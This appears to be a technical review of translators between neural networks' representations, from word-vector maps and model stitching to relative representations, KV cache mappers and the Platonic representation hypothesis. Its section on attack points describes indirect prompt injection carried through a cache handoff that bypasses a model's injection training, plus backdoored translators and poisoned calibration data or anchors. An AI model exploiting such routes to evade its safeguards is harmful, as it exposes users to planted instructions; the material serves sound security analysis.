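# Translators between neural networks' representations: how they fail and how they can be attacked

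## What a representation translator is and where it can go wrong

A representation translator is a function that converts the vectors one neural network computes internally into vectors that another network can use. Many translators are a single matrix, often with a constant vector added. Engineers need them because two networks that do the same job rarely store their intermediate results in the same form, so one network can't use the other's vectors without conversion. Researchers first used translators to compare networks and later built them into larger systems. In those systems, the second network acts on vectors it did not compute, which raises the question of whether a translator adds security weaknesses that neither network has alone.

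### Representations and their coordinates

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The representation of an input at a given layer is the list of numbers, or vector, that the layer produces for it, with one number per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formal definition, which stacks the vectors for N inputs into a matrix with N rows, one per input, and D columns, one per neuron. Each row is a point in a D-dimensional space. In a trained image classifier, two photographs of cats usually lie close together in that space, and a photograph of a car lies farther away.

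The meaning of a network's representations lies in how the points relate to each other, and their coordinates are largely accidental. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026), a doctoral thesis on translating between networks, gives the example of two classifiers trained separately on the same images. One represents "fluffy Persian cat" with 512 coordinates, beginning 0.82, −0.34, 0.91. The other uses 2,048 coordinates, beginning −0.47, 0.65, −0.23. They differ because the architecture fixes the number of neurons, the random starting weights determine which neuron ends up doing what, and the path of training adds further variation.

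A short proof in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) shows that two networks can compute the same function with different hidden vectors. Suppose a network computes f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where σ applies the same function to each number separately, and let P be a matrix that reorders the hidden neurons. If we replace W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ (where Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped), the new output is W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x). This equals the old output for every input, because σ(PW₁x) = Pσ(W₁x) and PᵀP is the identity, but the entries of the hidden vector are now in a different order. If σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the output unchanged.

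Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have representations that are hard to align. Reordering neurons preserves the distances between points in a representation, but rescaling them does not. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of function-preserving changes affects the representation only by adding, duplicating or scaling features. Added features are the most difficult of these for a translator. For example, the target model may contain a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, which changes the representation but not the output. If the source model (the one whose representation is translated) has no counterpart to that neuron, a linear map generally cannot reproduce its activations.

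Other theory is more encouraging. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) show that if classifiers and next-word predictors were trained to the optimum on unlimited data, every training run would give the same representations just before the output layer, up to an unknown linear transformation. Earlier layers would agree approximately up to a rigid transformation (a rotation, reflection or shift), with an error that depends on how much the later layers stretch or shrink distances. A neuron that has no effect on the output is an extreme case of such distortion, so this result is compatible with that of Theiss and colleagues. But the result assumes ideal conditions. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) starts from a similar theorem, for models whose output probabilities are equal, and notes that independently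 trained models will almost never meet that condition exactly. Theory therefore gives a reason to try a simple map but doesn't guarantee how well it will work for a given pair of models.

### Fitting the map

People usually fit a translator using calibration data, which are inputs run through both models. Row i of the matrix X is the source model's vector for input i, and row i of Y is the vector for the same input from the target model, which receives the translation. An affine map sends a source vector x to xW + b, where the matrix W can rotate, stretch and mix coordinates and the vector b shifts the result. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, framed translation between separately trained networks as an affine map, with a linear version (b = 0) and an orthogonal version (rotations and reflections only) as special cases.

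Least squares chooses the W that minimizes the sum of squared differences between XW and Y. The solution is W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, if the inverse exists. To obtain b as well, one subtracts the column means x̄ and ȳ from X and Y before solving for W, then sets b = ȳ − x̄W.

Inverting XᵀX fails or becomes unstable when neurons are strongly correlated or calibration inputs are few, because the matrix is then singular or close to it. Small random variations in the data can then produce large weights. Klabunde and colleagues relay a related warning that when a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, an invertible linear map connects any two full-rank representations, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the two networks have anything in common. The test is how well the map performs on inputs that were not used to fit it.

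Ridge regression deals with the unstable inverse by penalising large weights. It minimises the same squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared entries of W, and its solution is

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where I is the identity matrix and λ a small positive number. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, working at NVIDIA, use this formula with λ = 0.01 to convert the internal states of one language model into those of another. Their source features can number in the tens of thousands and overlap heavily, which leaves XᵀX nearly singular. Their calibration data are 500 sequences of educational web text, each 1,024 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one).

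The drawback of this stability is that the translator carries over little from directions in which the calibration data hardly vary. If the squared components of the calibration vectors along some direction sum to s², ridge keeps a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of what least squares would carry over from that direction. The fraction is almost 1 where the data vary a great deal.

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment minimises the same squared error under the constraint WᵀW = I, which limits W to rotations and reflections. If the singular value decomposition of XᵀY is UΣVᵀ, with U and V orthogonal and Σ diagonal, then the best W is UVᵀ. In *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) compare all three methods for face-recognition models and note that Procrustes preserves angles and relative distances, while least squares may also stretch and shear. Procrustes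 needs the same number of dimensions on both sides, so they pad the shorter vectors with zeros.

The following two-dimensional example illustrates the methods, leaving out b for simplicity. The source model places a cat at (2, 0) and a car at (0, 1). The target model places the same cat at (0, 2) and the car at (−1, 0). Then XᵀY has the rows (0, 4) and (−1, 0). In its decomposition, U is the identity, Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and Vᵀ has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). So W = UVᵀ = Vᵀ, which is a quarter turn anticlockwise. It sends a dog that the source model places at (2, 1) to (−1, 2), although the fitting did not use the dog. The cat alone would not have been enough to determine W, because a reflection also sends (2, 0) to (0, 2). The car rules out that reflection.

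Least squares finds the same quarter turn here. Ridge with λ = 1 gives the rows (0, 0.8) and (−0.5, 0), so the cat lands at (0, 1.6) and the car at (−0.5, 0). Ridge shrinks the cat's direction, where s² = 4, by a fifth and the car's, where s² = 1, by half. If the target model had placed the car at (−3, 0), least squares would have stretched the map to hit both points exactly, while Procrustes would have returned the same quarter turn and missed the car by 2. Least squares would be the better choice if the stretch were a real difference between the models, and Procrustes if it were noise in a small sample.

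Other translators are small neural networks trained step by step. No closed formula applies to them, but what they learn still depends on their training data.

### Three uses

The oldest use of representation translators is to compare networks. If a simple map turns one network's representations into another's, the two have organised their inputs in similar ways. Klabunde and colleagues stress that outputs alone cannot show this, since networks with different representations can produce similar outputs. One family of tests, model stitching, joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small map and checks whether the combined network still works.

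The second use is to connect an encoder, a network that turns an image, a sound or a text into a vector, to a model it was not trained with. This kind of translator is usually called an adapter. In a vision-language model, an adapter turns an image encoder's output into vectors that a language model can process alongside words. Similar maps convert the entries of one text database into the format of another.

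The newest use of translators is to pass internal states between language models. When a language model reads a text, every layer computes two vectors for each token, a key and a value, and stores them in the KV cache, which the model uses to write its answer. Filling the cache takes longer for longer texts, and a second model that takes over a long conversation would normally have to process all of it again to fill its own cache. A cache mapper, the kind of translator that Heo and colleagues built, converts the first model's cache so that the second can continue from it.

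When a translator is used to compare networks, a poor fit is a finding about those networks, but in a joined or handed-over system it causes faults in everything the target model does next.

### Failure without an attacker

An off-distribution input is unlike the calibration data. For example, a translator fitted on encyclopedia articles may be given computer code or a chat in another language. The source vectors will then vary along directions in which the calibration data hardly varied. Ridge regression suppresses those directions, and unregularised least squares may assign them erratic weights. A translator can have either problem and still have a low error on the calibration data.

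Information can also disappear. If the source model discarded a detail, such as the small print in a photograph, no translator can recover it from the model's vectors. The translator can lose more information. A linear map from 2,048 dimensions to 512 must merge some vectors that the source model kept apart. A linear map from 512 dimensions to 2,048 can reach at most a 512-dimensional subspace of the target's space, however good the fit.

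Fitting a translator by squared error can cause a subtler loss. The error weights each direction by how much the vectors vary along it, so a translator can achieve a low error while distorting a low-variance direction that the target model's behaviour depends on. Ordinary inputs may seldom expose this fault, but an attacker can search for it.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model make a mistake. In the standard image case, a person still recognises the object and may not notice the change, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards agency NIST (2025). Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter each one within a fixed limit, such as a maximum change per pixel. Measured robust accuracy is normally an upper bound,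 because a stronger attack might succeed where the tested one failed. NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks.

An attacker with white-box access knows everything about a system, including its architecture and parameters. An attacker with black-box access knows little or nothing about the system's internals and typically can only send inputs and observe outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker gets around this limit by building the attack on a model they can inspect and then using it on another. Such attacks can pass between models without a translator, so experiments on translators must distinguish this direct transfer from transfer through the translator.

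A jailbreak is an input with which a user tries to get past the restrictions on a language model's output, for instance to obtain an answer that the model would normally refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party rather than the user plants instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will process. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel.

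### Where an attacker can act

Under native inference, where the target model reads the input itself, an outside attacker has only the input to work with. Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-in-the-Middle*, observe that a handoff through a translator puts further components between the input and the answer, each of which an attacker can target. Their framework concerns language-model caches, but its logic applies to translators generally. There are four places:

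- The input. An attacker can always alter it, but the source model now encodes it first. Baser and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant whose main model has had training to ignore planted instructions. To save money it delegates the reading of a web page to a cheaper model and receives that model's cache through a mapper. The main model then writes its answer without ever having computed its own representation of the page, which is what its training prepared it to do.
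- The source model. An attacker may tamper with it or replace it, for example by publishing an altered copy that a developer downloads, or by running it on a machine outside the developer's control. A mapper accepts vectors from any model with the source's architecture, so the substitution need not cause an error.
- The translator or its calibration data. Anyone who knows the weights of both models and of the translator can treat the whole chain as one network and optimise an input against it. A supplier could also hide a backdoor in the translator, a behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Tampering with calibration data works more indirectly: every calibration input adds a term to XᵀX and to XᵀY, so an attacker who can insert inputs can shift W.
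- The vectors in storage or transit. Whoever can write to a database or cache can change a representation directly, without finding an input that would produce it. This is a representation-space attack, in contrast to a data-space attack, which alters the input. An attacker with permission only to read the vectors may still try to recover the original text or image.

Repetition can make problems worse at any of the four. When models pass a conversation back and forth, each mapper converts vectors that an earlier mapper has already converted, and the errors can build up. Baser and colleagues point out that users of some coding assistants can switch models by command, which would let an attacker trigger the repetition.

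Testing whether a translator has added a weakness requires comparing the joined system with both the target model and the source model working alone. Baser and colleagues subtract the attack success rate under native inference, where the target model reads the input itself, from the rate through the handoff. A positive difference means that the target model is more vulnerable through the handoff, but the translator may not be the cause. If the source model follows planted instructions when it works alone, the joined system may follow them for the same reason. Only a success rate above that of the more vulnerable model points to a weakness that neither model has alone.

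## From word-vector maps to relative representations, 2013 to 2024

### Maps between word vectors

An early translator, described in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation* (Mikolov, Le and Sutskever, 2013), worked on word vectors from human languages. A small network learns these vectors by predicting a word from its neighbours in running text, or the neighbours from the word. Words that occur in similar contexts, such as "school" and "university", get similar vectors. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever plotted the vectors of the English words for one to five and their Spanish counterparts, reduced to two dimensions and rotated by hand, and found that the two sets of points had much the same arrangement.

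This suggested that a matrix W fitted on known word pairs might also translate other words. Mikolov and colleagues chose W to minimise the squared error on the 5,000 most frequent English words and their translations from Google Translate. To translate a new word with vector x, they computed Wx and picked the Spanish word whose vector had the highest cosine with it. (The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.)

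They tested the map on the next 1,000 words by frequency. With word vectors from a modest public text collection, the nearest Spanish word was the dictionary translation for 33% of English words, and the translation was among the nearest five for 51%. Matching words by spelling achieved 13% and 24%. With word vectors from several billion words of news text, the map's figures rose to 53% and 75%.

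The paper's abstract reports almost 90% accuracy within the top five translations, but this figure covers only about half of the vocabulary. Mikolov and colleagues obtained it by skipping every word whose translated vector Wx had a cosine similarity below 0.6 with the nearest Spanish vector. This threshold detects some failures, since a translated vector far from every Spanish vector is probably wrong, but it misses errors where the vector lands close to the wrong word.

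Accuracy also fell on words unlike the calibration data. For words ranked 15,000 to 19,000 by frequency, the correct translation was among the top five candidates around 60% of the time, but only 25% of the time with vectors from the smaller text collection. From English to Vietnamese, the correct translation ranked first for 10% of words and in the top five for 30%. Mikolov and colleagues counted only exact matches as correct, and they attributed the low Vietnamese scores partly to the many synonyms in that vocabulary.

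Later researchers tried to do without the dictionary. Conneau and colleagues (2018) trained a network to distinguish translated source vectors from real target vectors, and adjusted W until the network could no longer tell them apart. They then used the most reliable word pairs under that W as calibration data for an orthogonal Procrustes fit. This method can work only if the two clouds of word vectors have nearly the same shape, because shape is the only clue to which words correspond.

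Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tested that assumption on languages outside the original study. They compared the method with a simpler alternative that takes words spelled identically in both languages as known pairs and applies the Procrustes fit directly. The table gives the percentage of test words whose nearest target word was a correct translation.

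| English to | No known pairs | Identically spelled words as pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.89 | 82.62 |
| Polish | 46.83 | 52.63 |
| Hungarian | 45.06 | 46.56 |
| Turkish | 32.71 | 39.22 |
| Finnish | 0.09 | 28.01 |
| Greek | 0.07 | 42.96 |
| Estonian | 0.00 | 31.45 |

A shortage of text does not explain the zeros, since a Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words gave the same result. Even for English and Spanish, accuracy was close to zero when their vectors came from different kinds of text (parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia or medical documents). Accuracy also fell from 81.89% to 0.00% when Søgaard and colleagues trained the Spanish vectors with a different algorithm from the English ones, although the Spanish vectors were of comparable quality on their own.

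The method could have failed because no good linear map existed between the two spaces, or because one existed and the method didn't find it. The evidence points mostly to a failed search. A handful of shared spellings was enough to recover a usable map for Finnish, Greek and Estonian (right-hand column), and about one run in ten of the unsupervised method reached the Turkish level for these languages. But the spaces differ as well. With the same kind of supervision, Finnish reached only a third of the Spanish score. When Søgaard and colleagues drew ten samples of frequent English nouns and linked each noun to its nearest neighbours, only one sample had the same pattern of links in Spanish.

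### Model stitching

A dictionary shows whether a word vector has landed in the right place. The hidden layers of an image classifier have no dictionary, so Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, checked whether a second network could still classify images from the translated vectors. Their procedure, model stitching, has five steps:

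1. Take two trained classifiers, a source B and a target A, and freeze their weights.
2. Cut both after layer ℓ, keeping the first ℓ layers of B and the remaining layers of A.
3. Put a small affine map s, the stitching layer, between the two parts.
4. Run labelled images through the joined network and adjust only s to reduce the classification error.
5. Compare the test error of the joined network with the error of A alone.

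If B≤ℓ stands for the first part of B and A>ℓ for the last part of A, the stitched network is the composition

F = A>ℓ ∘ s ∘ B≤ℓ,

which means that an input passes through B≤ℓ, then s, then A>ℓ. In convolutional networks, which keep a grid of vectors for the different positions in an image, s usually applies the same small matrix at every position. It can mix the channels (the entries of each vector) but can't rearrange the picture.

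Lenc and Vedaldi's target was AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers. One source network had learned from the same ImageNet photographs, another from Places, a collection of scenes, and a third from a mixture of the two. AlexNet alone put the wrong label first on 43% of test images. The stitched networks had these error rates:

| Cut after convolutional layer | ImageNet source | Places source | Mixed source |
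|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

Without a stitching layer the error was above 99%, so the target network could not use the raw coordinates. Adding one made the first layers almost interchangeable, even between networks trained on different kinds of images, but later layers were less so. Lenc and Vedaldi attribute this to early layers computing generic image features and later ones specialising in the training task.

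The stitching layer in this experiment learned from the classification error, but it could instead have learned to reproduce the target's own vectors, as the word maps did. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, calling them task-loss matching and direct matching. For direct matching, they used the least-squares and Procrustes solutions. For task-loss matching, they started from the least-squares solution to avoid poor local optima, then trained the stitch by gradient descent to make the joined network match the target's output probabilities.

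They joined pairs of networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights, on two image tasks and three architectures. On ResNet-20, a 20-layer classifier, task-loss matching kept nearly all of the target's accuracy at most layers. The worst stitch, after the first convolution, kept 80% of it. Direct matching did fairly well at many layers, but its accuracy collapsed at several others.

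A translator can therefore reproduce the target's vectors as closely as a linear map allows, and the target network can still fail when it uses them. Lenc and Vedaldi had found the same divergence in a related experiment, where they fitted maps within a single network to compensate for turning the image upside down. From the third convolutional layer on, maps fitted to the features had the smaller reconstruction error but the larger classification error. Csiszárik and colleagues offer a partial explanation. They decomposed the representations into principal components, which rank directions by how much the data vary along them, and found that a component's variance did not directly reflect how much information it held. Minimizing squared error can thus lose a low-variance component that the target needs.

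The broadest claims for stitching came from Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. They describe two extreme possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces a network whose internals are incompatible with all others. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations. To decide between these they defined a stitching penalty. For a source representation r, a target A, a loss L such as test error, and a set S of permitted stitching layers, the penalty at layer ℓ is

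min over s in S of L(A>ℓ ∘ s ∘ r) − L(A).

The definition uses an infimum, the lowest value that the loss can approach, and training s gives an estimate of it. If A has an error rate of 5% and the best stitched network has one of 7%, the penalty is two percentage points. A penalty of zero means that r works as well in A as A's own first ℓ layers do, and a negative penalty means that it works better.

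Stitching mostly raised error only slightly. For networks that differed only in their random starting weights, it raised error by up to 3 percentage points, whichever layer was stitched, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Bansal and colleagues also stitched networks that had learned their features from unlabelled ImageNet photographs onto one trained on the labels, which raised error by up to 5 points. The early layers of networks trained only to separate animals from objects were about as useful to a ten-class target network as its own early layers.

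Some penalties were negative. The early layers of a network trained on 25,000 images improved a target network trained on 10,000, and the layers of a wide network improved a narrow one. Bansal and colleagues point out that the better-trained network could instead have learned features that the weaker one was unable to use. They conclude that good networks learn similar representations, and that more data, width or training time gives better versions of the same ones.

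The stitching layer may compute the features the target network needs instead of translating the source network's features. Bansal and colleagues therefore kept the layer simple and repeated the test with an untrained source network. The penalty was high, especially at later layers. The control is less decisive at early layers, where the penalty was smaller even with random features.

A stitching layer can also discard whatever the target network does not need. Appending 1,000 random numbers to every source vector would lower centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common similarity score that compares the pairwise similarities between inputs in two representations, but a stitching layer could give the extra numbers zero weight. Bansal and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the random numbers contain no information about the task. However, a low stitching penalty applies only to one task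 and one set of test images. Experiments in 2023 found that stitched networks can keep their accuracy but lose robustness, and from 2022 on other researchers questioned whether a successful stitch shows that the networks share features.

### Relative representations

A stitching layer needs training for every new pair of networks. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, avoided this by describing each input through its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, the anchors. Let e(x) be an encoder's vector for input x and let a₁, …, aₖ be the anchors. The relative representation of x is the list of k cosines

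r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₖ))).

Each model computes this list with its own encoder, and both use the same anchors in the same order. The anchors can also be matched pairs, such as a sentence for one model and its translation for the other. The list has k entries regardless of the encoder's width, so models with 384 and 768 dimensions produce vectors of equal length.

Cosines are a good choice because rotating and rescaling the whole space leaves them alone. Let Q be a rotation or reflection, so that QᵀQ is the identity, and let c be a positive number. If every vector v becomes cQv, the cosine between u and v becomes

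c²uᵀQᵀQv / (c‖u‖ · c‖v‖) = uᵀv / (‖u‖‖v‖),

which is its old value. Shifting all the vectors by a constant does change the cosines, and Moschella and colleagues rely on the normalisation steps in common networks to keep the vectors centred.

They stitch by training a decoder (for instance, a classifier) once on the relative representations from one encoder, then replacing that encoder with another. "Zero-shot" here means that they train nothing further after the replacement. They first compared two public sets of English word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, using 300 anchors and about 20,000 shared words. The average cosine similarity between a word's vectors in the two sets was 0.01 in the original coordinates and 0.86 in the relative ones.

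In a harder test, a classifier learned to tell good Amazon reviews from bad ones in English, then classified reviews in other languages using encoders trained on those languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100, was 90 on English, 83 on Spanish, 78 on French and 66 on Japanese. With the original coordinates, the scores on the other three languages were between 44 and 54.

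On images, swapping one vision encoder for another lowered scores more when the classes were finer. With 20 broad classes, scores typically fell from about 90 with the original encoder to the high 70s or low 80s. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, one classifier fell from 82 with its own encoder to 62 with its best substitute, and the worst combination fell from 79 to 31. Raw coordinates, where the dimensions matched, scored less than 0.1 on ImageNet. Relative representations therefore transferred far better than raw coordinates, but a system built this way would still have lost much of its accuracy.

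One reason for such losses is that trained networks can differ by more than a rotation and a change of scale. For example, let x = (1, 0) represent an input and let the only anchor be a = (1, 1). Their cosine is 1/√2, or 0.707. A quarter turn moves them to (0, 1) and (−1, 1) and leaves the cosine unchanged. If another model instead stretches the second axis by a factor of 3, x stays at (1, 0), but the anchor moves to (1, 3) and the cosine falls to 1/√10, or 0.316. A decoder trained on the first model would then receive a much lower similarity for the same input.

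Two ReLU networks that compute the same function can differ by this kind of stretch, because rescaling a neuron's weights need not change the output. The distortion also varies from anchor to anchor. The cosine between x and an anchor at (0, 1) is 0 both before and after the stretch, so the decoder would receive some correct coordinates and some incorrect ones.

### Direct translation in closed form

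The method of Moschella and colleagues requires decoders trained on relative representations, which excludes the many decoders that already exist. A year later, *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, by several of the same researchers, removed this requirement by using the anchors to fit a map directly from one model's space to the other's. The new method first standardises each coordinate to zero mean and unit variance, which would undo the stretch in the example above but not a stretch along a diagonal. It then fits the map by least squares, by Procrustes or, in the affine case, by gradient descent.

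They joined several pretrained encoders to simple classifiers built for other encoders. The table shows the average accuracy on five of their datasets.

| Dataset | Own encoder | No translation | Relative | Least squares | Procrustes | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
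| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| TREC (types of question) | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia topics) | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Every kind of direct map beat relative representations on these datasets, usually by a wide margin. Some of the difference may come from information that cosines discard, such as the length of a text vector, which is related to how frequent its tokens are. Results also varied widely around the averages. On DBpedia the standard deviation was above 0.2 for most methods, including the classifiers with their own encoders.

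Procrustes, the more restricted map, did better than least squares on all five. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* takes this as evidence that the encoders' spaces are mostly related by a rotation or reflection. Overfitting may also have contributed, because unregularised least squares is least stable when there are about as many anchors as dimensions, as there were in these experiments.

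Image autoencoders, which compress a picture and then rebuild it, gave different results. Between two training runs of the same autoencoder on handwritten digits, the affine map produced vectors with an average cosine of 0.94 to the true target vectors. The average was 0.90 for Procrustes and 0.79 for an orthogonal map derived from the least-squares solution. The paper concludes that autoencoder spaces differ by more than a rotation. But the rebuilt digits had the same error, 0.02, with all three maps. A poor match between vectors did almost no harm here, whereas in the experiments of Csiszárik and colleagues the best available match was sometimes not good enough. An engineer who measures only the distance between translated and true vectors could therefore judge a translator to be worse or better than it is.

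The method also worked between text and images. On a set of news articles with photographs, the researchers translated text vectors into an image encoder's space and gave them to a classifier trained on images. It classified the articles better from the translated text than from the photographs. Maiorca's thesis describes later applications to reinforcement learning and to brain scans of different people watching the same stimuli. All these applications require knowing which items in one space correspond to which in the other.

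### Dependence on anchors

Anchors therefore deserve the same scrutiny as the map itself. First, they must cover the encoder's space. Moschella and colleagues note that using a single anchor, or repeating the same one, collapses the relative representation. Having fewer anchors than dimensions has a milder form of the same effect, because some directions in the encoder's space are then at right angles to all the anchor vectors. Moving an input along such a direction changes its length, which scales all k of its cosines with the anchors by a common factor but keeps their proportions the same. Two inputs that differ only in that direction become almost impossible to tell apart.

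The results on images fit this account. RexNet was the only encoder with more dimensions than there were anchors, and the largest losses occurred when the decoder had been trained on its representations. With frozen encoders, accuracy rose steadily as Moschella and colleagues added anchors. The choice of anchors mattered less. For word vectors, they compared random words, frequent words, words near the centres of clusters, and words spread as far apart as possible. The last two performed slightly better than the others, and random words did nearly as well.

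They also tested imperfect anchors in the Amazon reviews experiment. One set paired English reviews with machine translations that contained errors, and the other used accurately translated Wikipedia sentences unrelated to shopping. Spanish scored 83 with the reviews and 79 with Wikipedia, French 78 and 70, and Japanese 66 with both. Moschella and colleagues attribute the modest size of the loss to the encoders, which had been pretrained on varied text and could represent both kinds of sentence sensibly. Anchors from another domain might work less well with an encoder trained on narrower text.

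Errors in machine translation are accidental, and nobody chose the Wikipedia sentences to do harm, so these experiments give only indirect evidence of what a deliberate attacker could achieve by corrupting anchors. The algebra does show how the damage would spread. In the earlier example, a quarter turn carries the source model's cat (2, 0), car (0, 1) and dog (2, 1) to their places in the target model, and the cat and the car are the anchors. An attacker could replace the target's car, at (−1, 0), with an item that the target places at (1, 0).

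With relative representations, the dog's cosine with the cat is still 0.894 in both models, but its cosine with the second anchor is 0.447 in the source and −0.447 in the target. The bad pair makes the second coordinate wrong for every input and leaves the first intact. With a Procrustes map, the bad pair changes W from a quarter turn into a reflection, and the dog lands at (1, 2) instead of (−1, 2). The fitting error would be zero because the reflection matches both pairs perfectly. With hundreds of anchors, a single bad pair would usually have little effect on W and would leave a large residual. A group of bad pairs that were consistent with each other would be harder to notice.

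### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Encouraged by the successes of stitching and anchors, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They picture a world Z of which photographs and captions are two projections. In their account, a model that becomes good enough at modelling either must capture the structure of Z, so image and text models come to agree. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. The hypothesis goes beyond the Anna Karenina scenario, in which good networks are alike, by specifying what they have in common.

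Huh and colleagues measured agreement between two models by finding each item's k nearest neighbours in both models and computing the share of neighbours that the two lists had in common. A score of 1 means the models agree on every neighbour. Among 78 vision models, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks agreed with each other more than weak ones did. The researchers then gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

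Huh and colleagues suggest several causes of convergence between models' representations. The more tasks a model must solve, the fewer representations suit all of them. And if a best representation exists, larger models are more likely to be able to express it. They also acknowledge that models trained on different kinds of input may never converge completely, since touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

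If the hypothesis held exactly, two models would give the same inner product for every pair of inputs, so that XXᵀ = YYᵀ. Some orthogonal matrix Q would then satisfy Y = XQ (after padding the shorter vectors with zeros), and Procrustes would find it. Agreement on nearest neighbours does not guarantee even an affine map between the representations. For example, the points 0, 1 and 3 on a line have the same nearest neighbours as 0, 1 and 100, but no affine map turns one set into the other.

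This difference is central to the best-known technical objection. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) observed that similarity scores can rise with model size for reasons unrelated to convergence, and that searching many pairs of layers for the best match inflates them further. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairing between inputs and recomputing the scores to measure how much similarity arises by chance. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the upward trend in CKA and in Procrustes distance then largely disappeared, while the trend in shared neighbours survived. Larger models were more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the items were. A rotation requires the distances to match, so the surviving evidence offers the least support for a linear translator.

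Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the agreement on neighbours is as informative as it looks. A collection of only 1,024 items may contain few vehicles to match with an image of a car, so the vision model and the language model pick the same ones. With millions of items, the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers kept the same 1,024 queries but enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

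That is a harder test, and 0.008 is still far above chance. When the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, agreement stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. They also found that agreement with vision models rises with a language model's strength but levels off in recent models. However, pairs of models trained on the same kind of input kept their agreement as the collection grew, so this objection applies more to maps from images to text than to maps between two language models.

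*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that models with randomly chosen weights scored higher on CKA than trained ones. Much of the similarity must therefore come from the architecture rather than from anything the models learned about the world. The study also found that a simple classifier could detect, across models, whether an answer would be correct with 66% accuracy, but that this information did not causally influence the models' predictions. A translator may thus successfully carry over information that the target model does not use.

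Some philosophical critics reject the inference that models with similar vectors represent a shared reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) appeals to the disjunction problem. If a neuron responds to cats and also to foxes seen at dusk, correlation alone can't determine whether it represents "cat", with some errors, or "cat or fox at dusk", with none. Two models could therefore agree perfectly because they share the same spurious correlation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across kinds of input but finds the Platonic claim unclear, because a probability distribution over events in the world isn't itself a representation and so can't be what representations converge to. Neither objection prevents a translator from working, but the first suggests that a translator could carry a mistake shared by both models from source to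 target unchanged.

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compared nearly sixty scientific models and found that their representations of small molecules aligned substantially, despite differences in architecture and input format. On structures unlike the training data, the representations grouped by architecture instead. A translator calibrated on the small molecules could therefore fail on the unfamiliar structures.

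## Stitched networks keep accuracy and lose robustness, 2023

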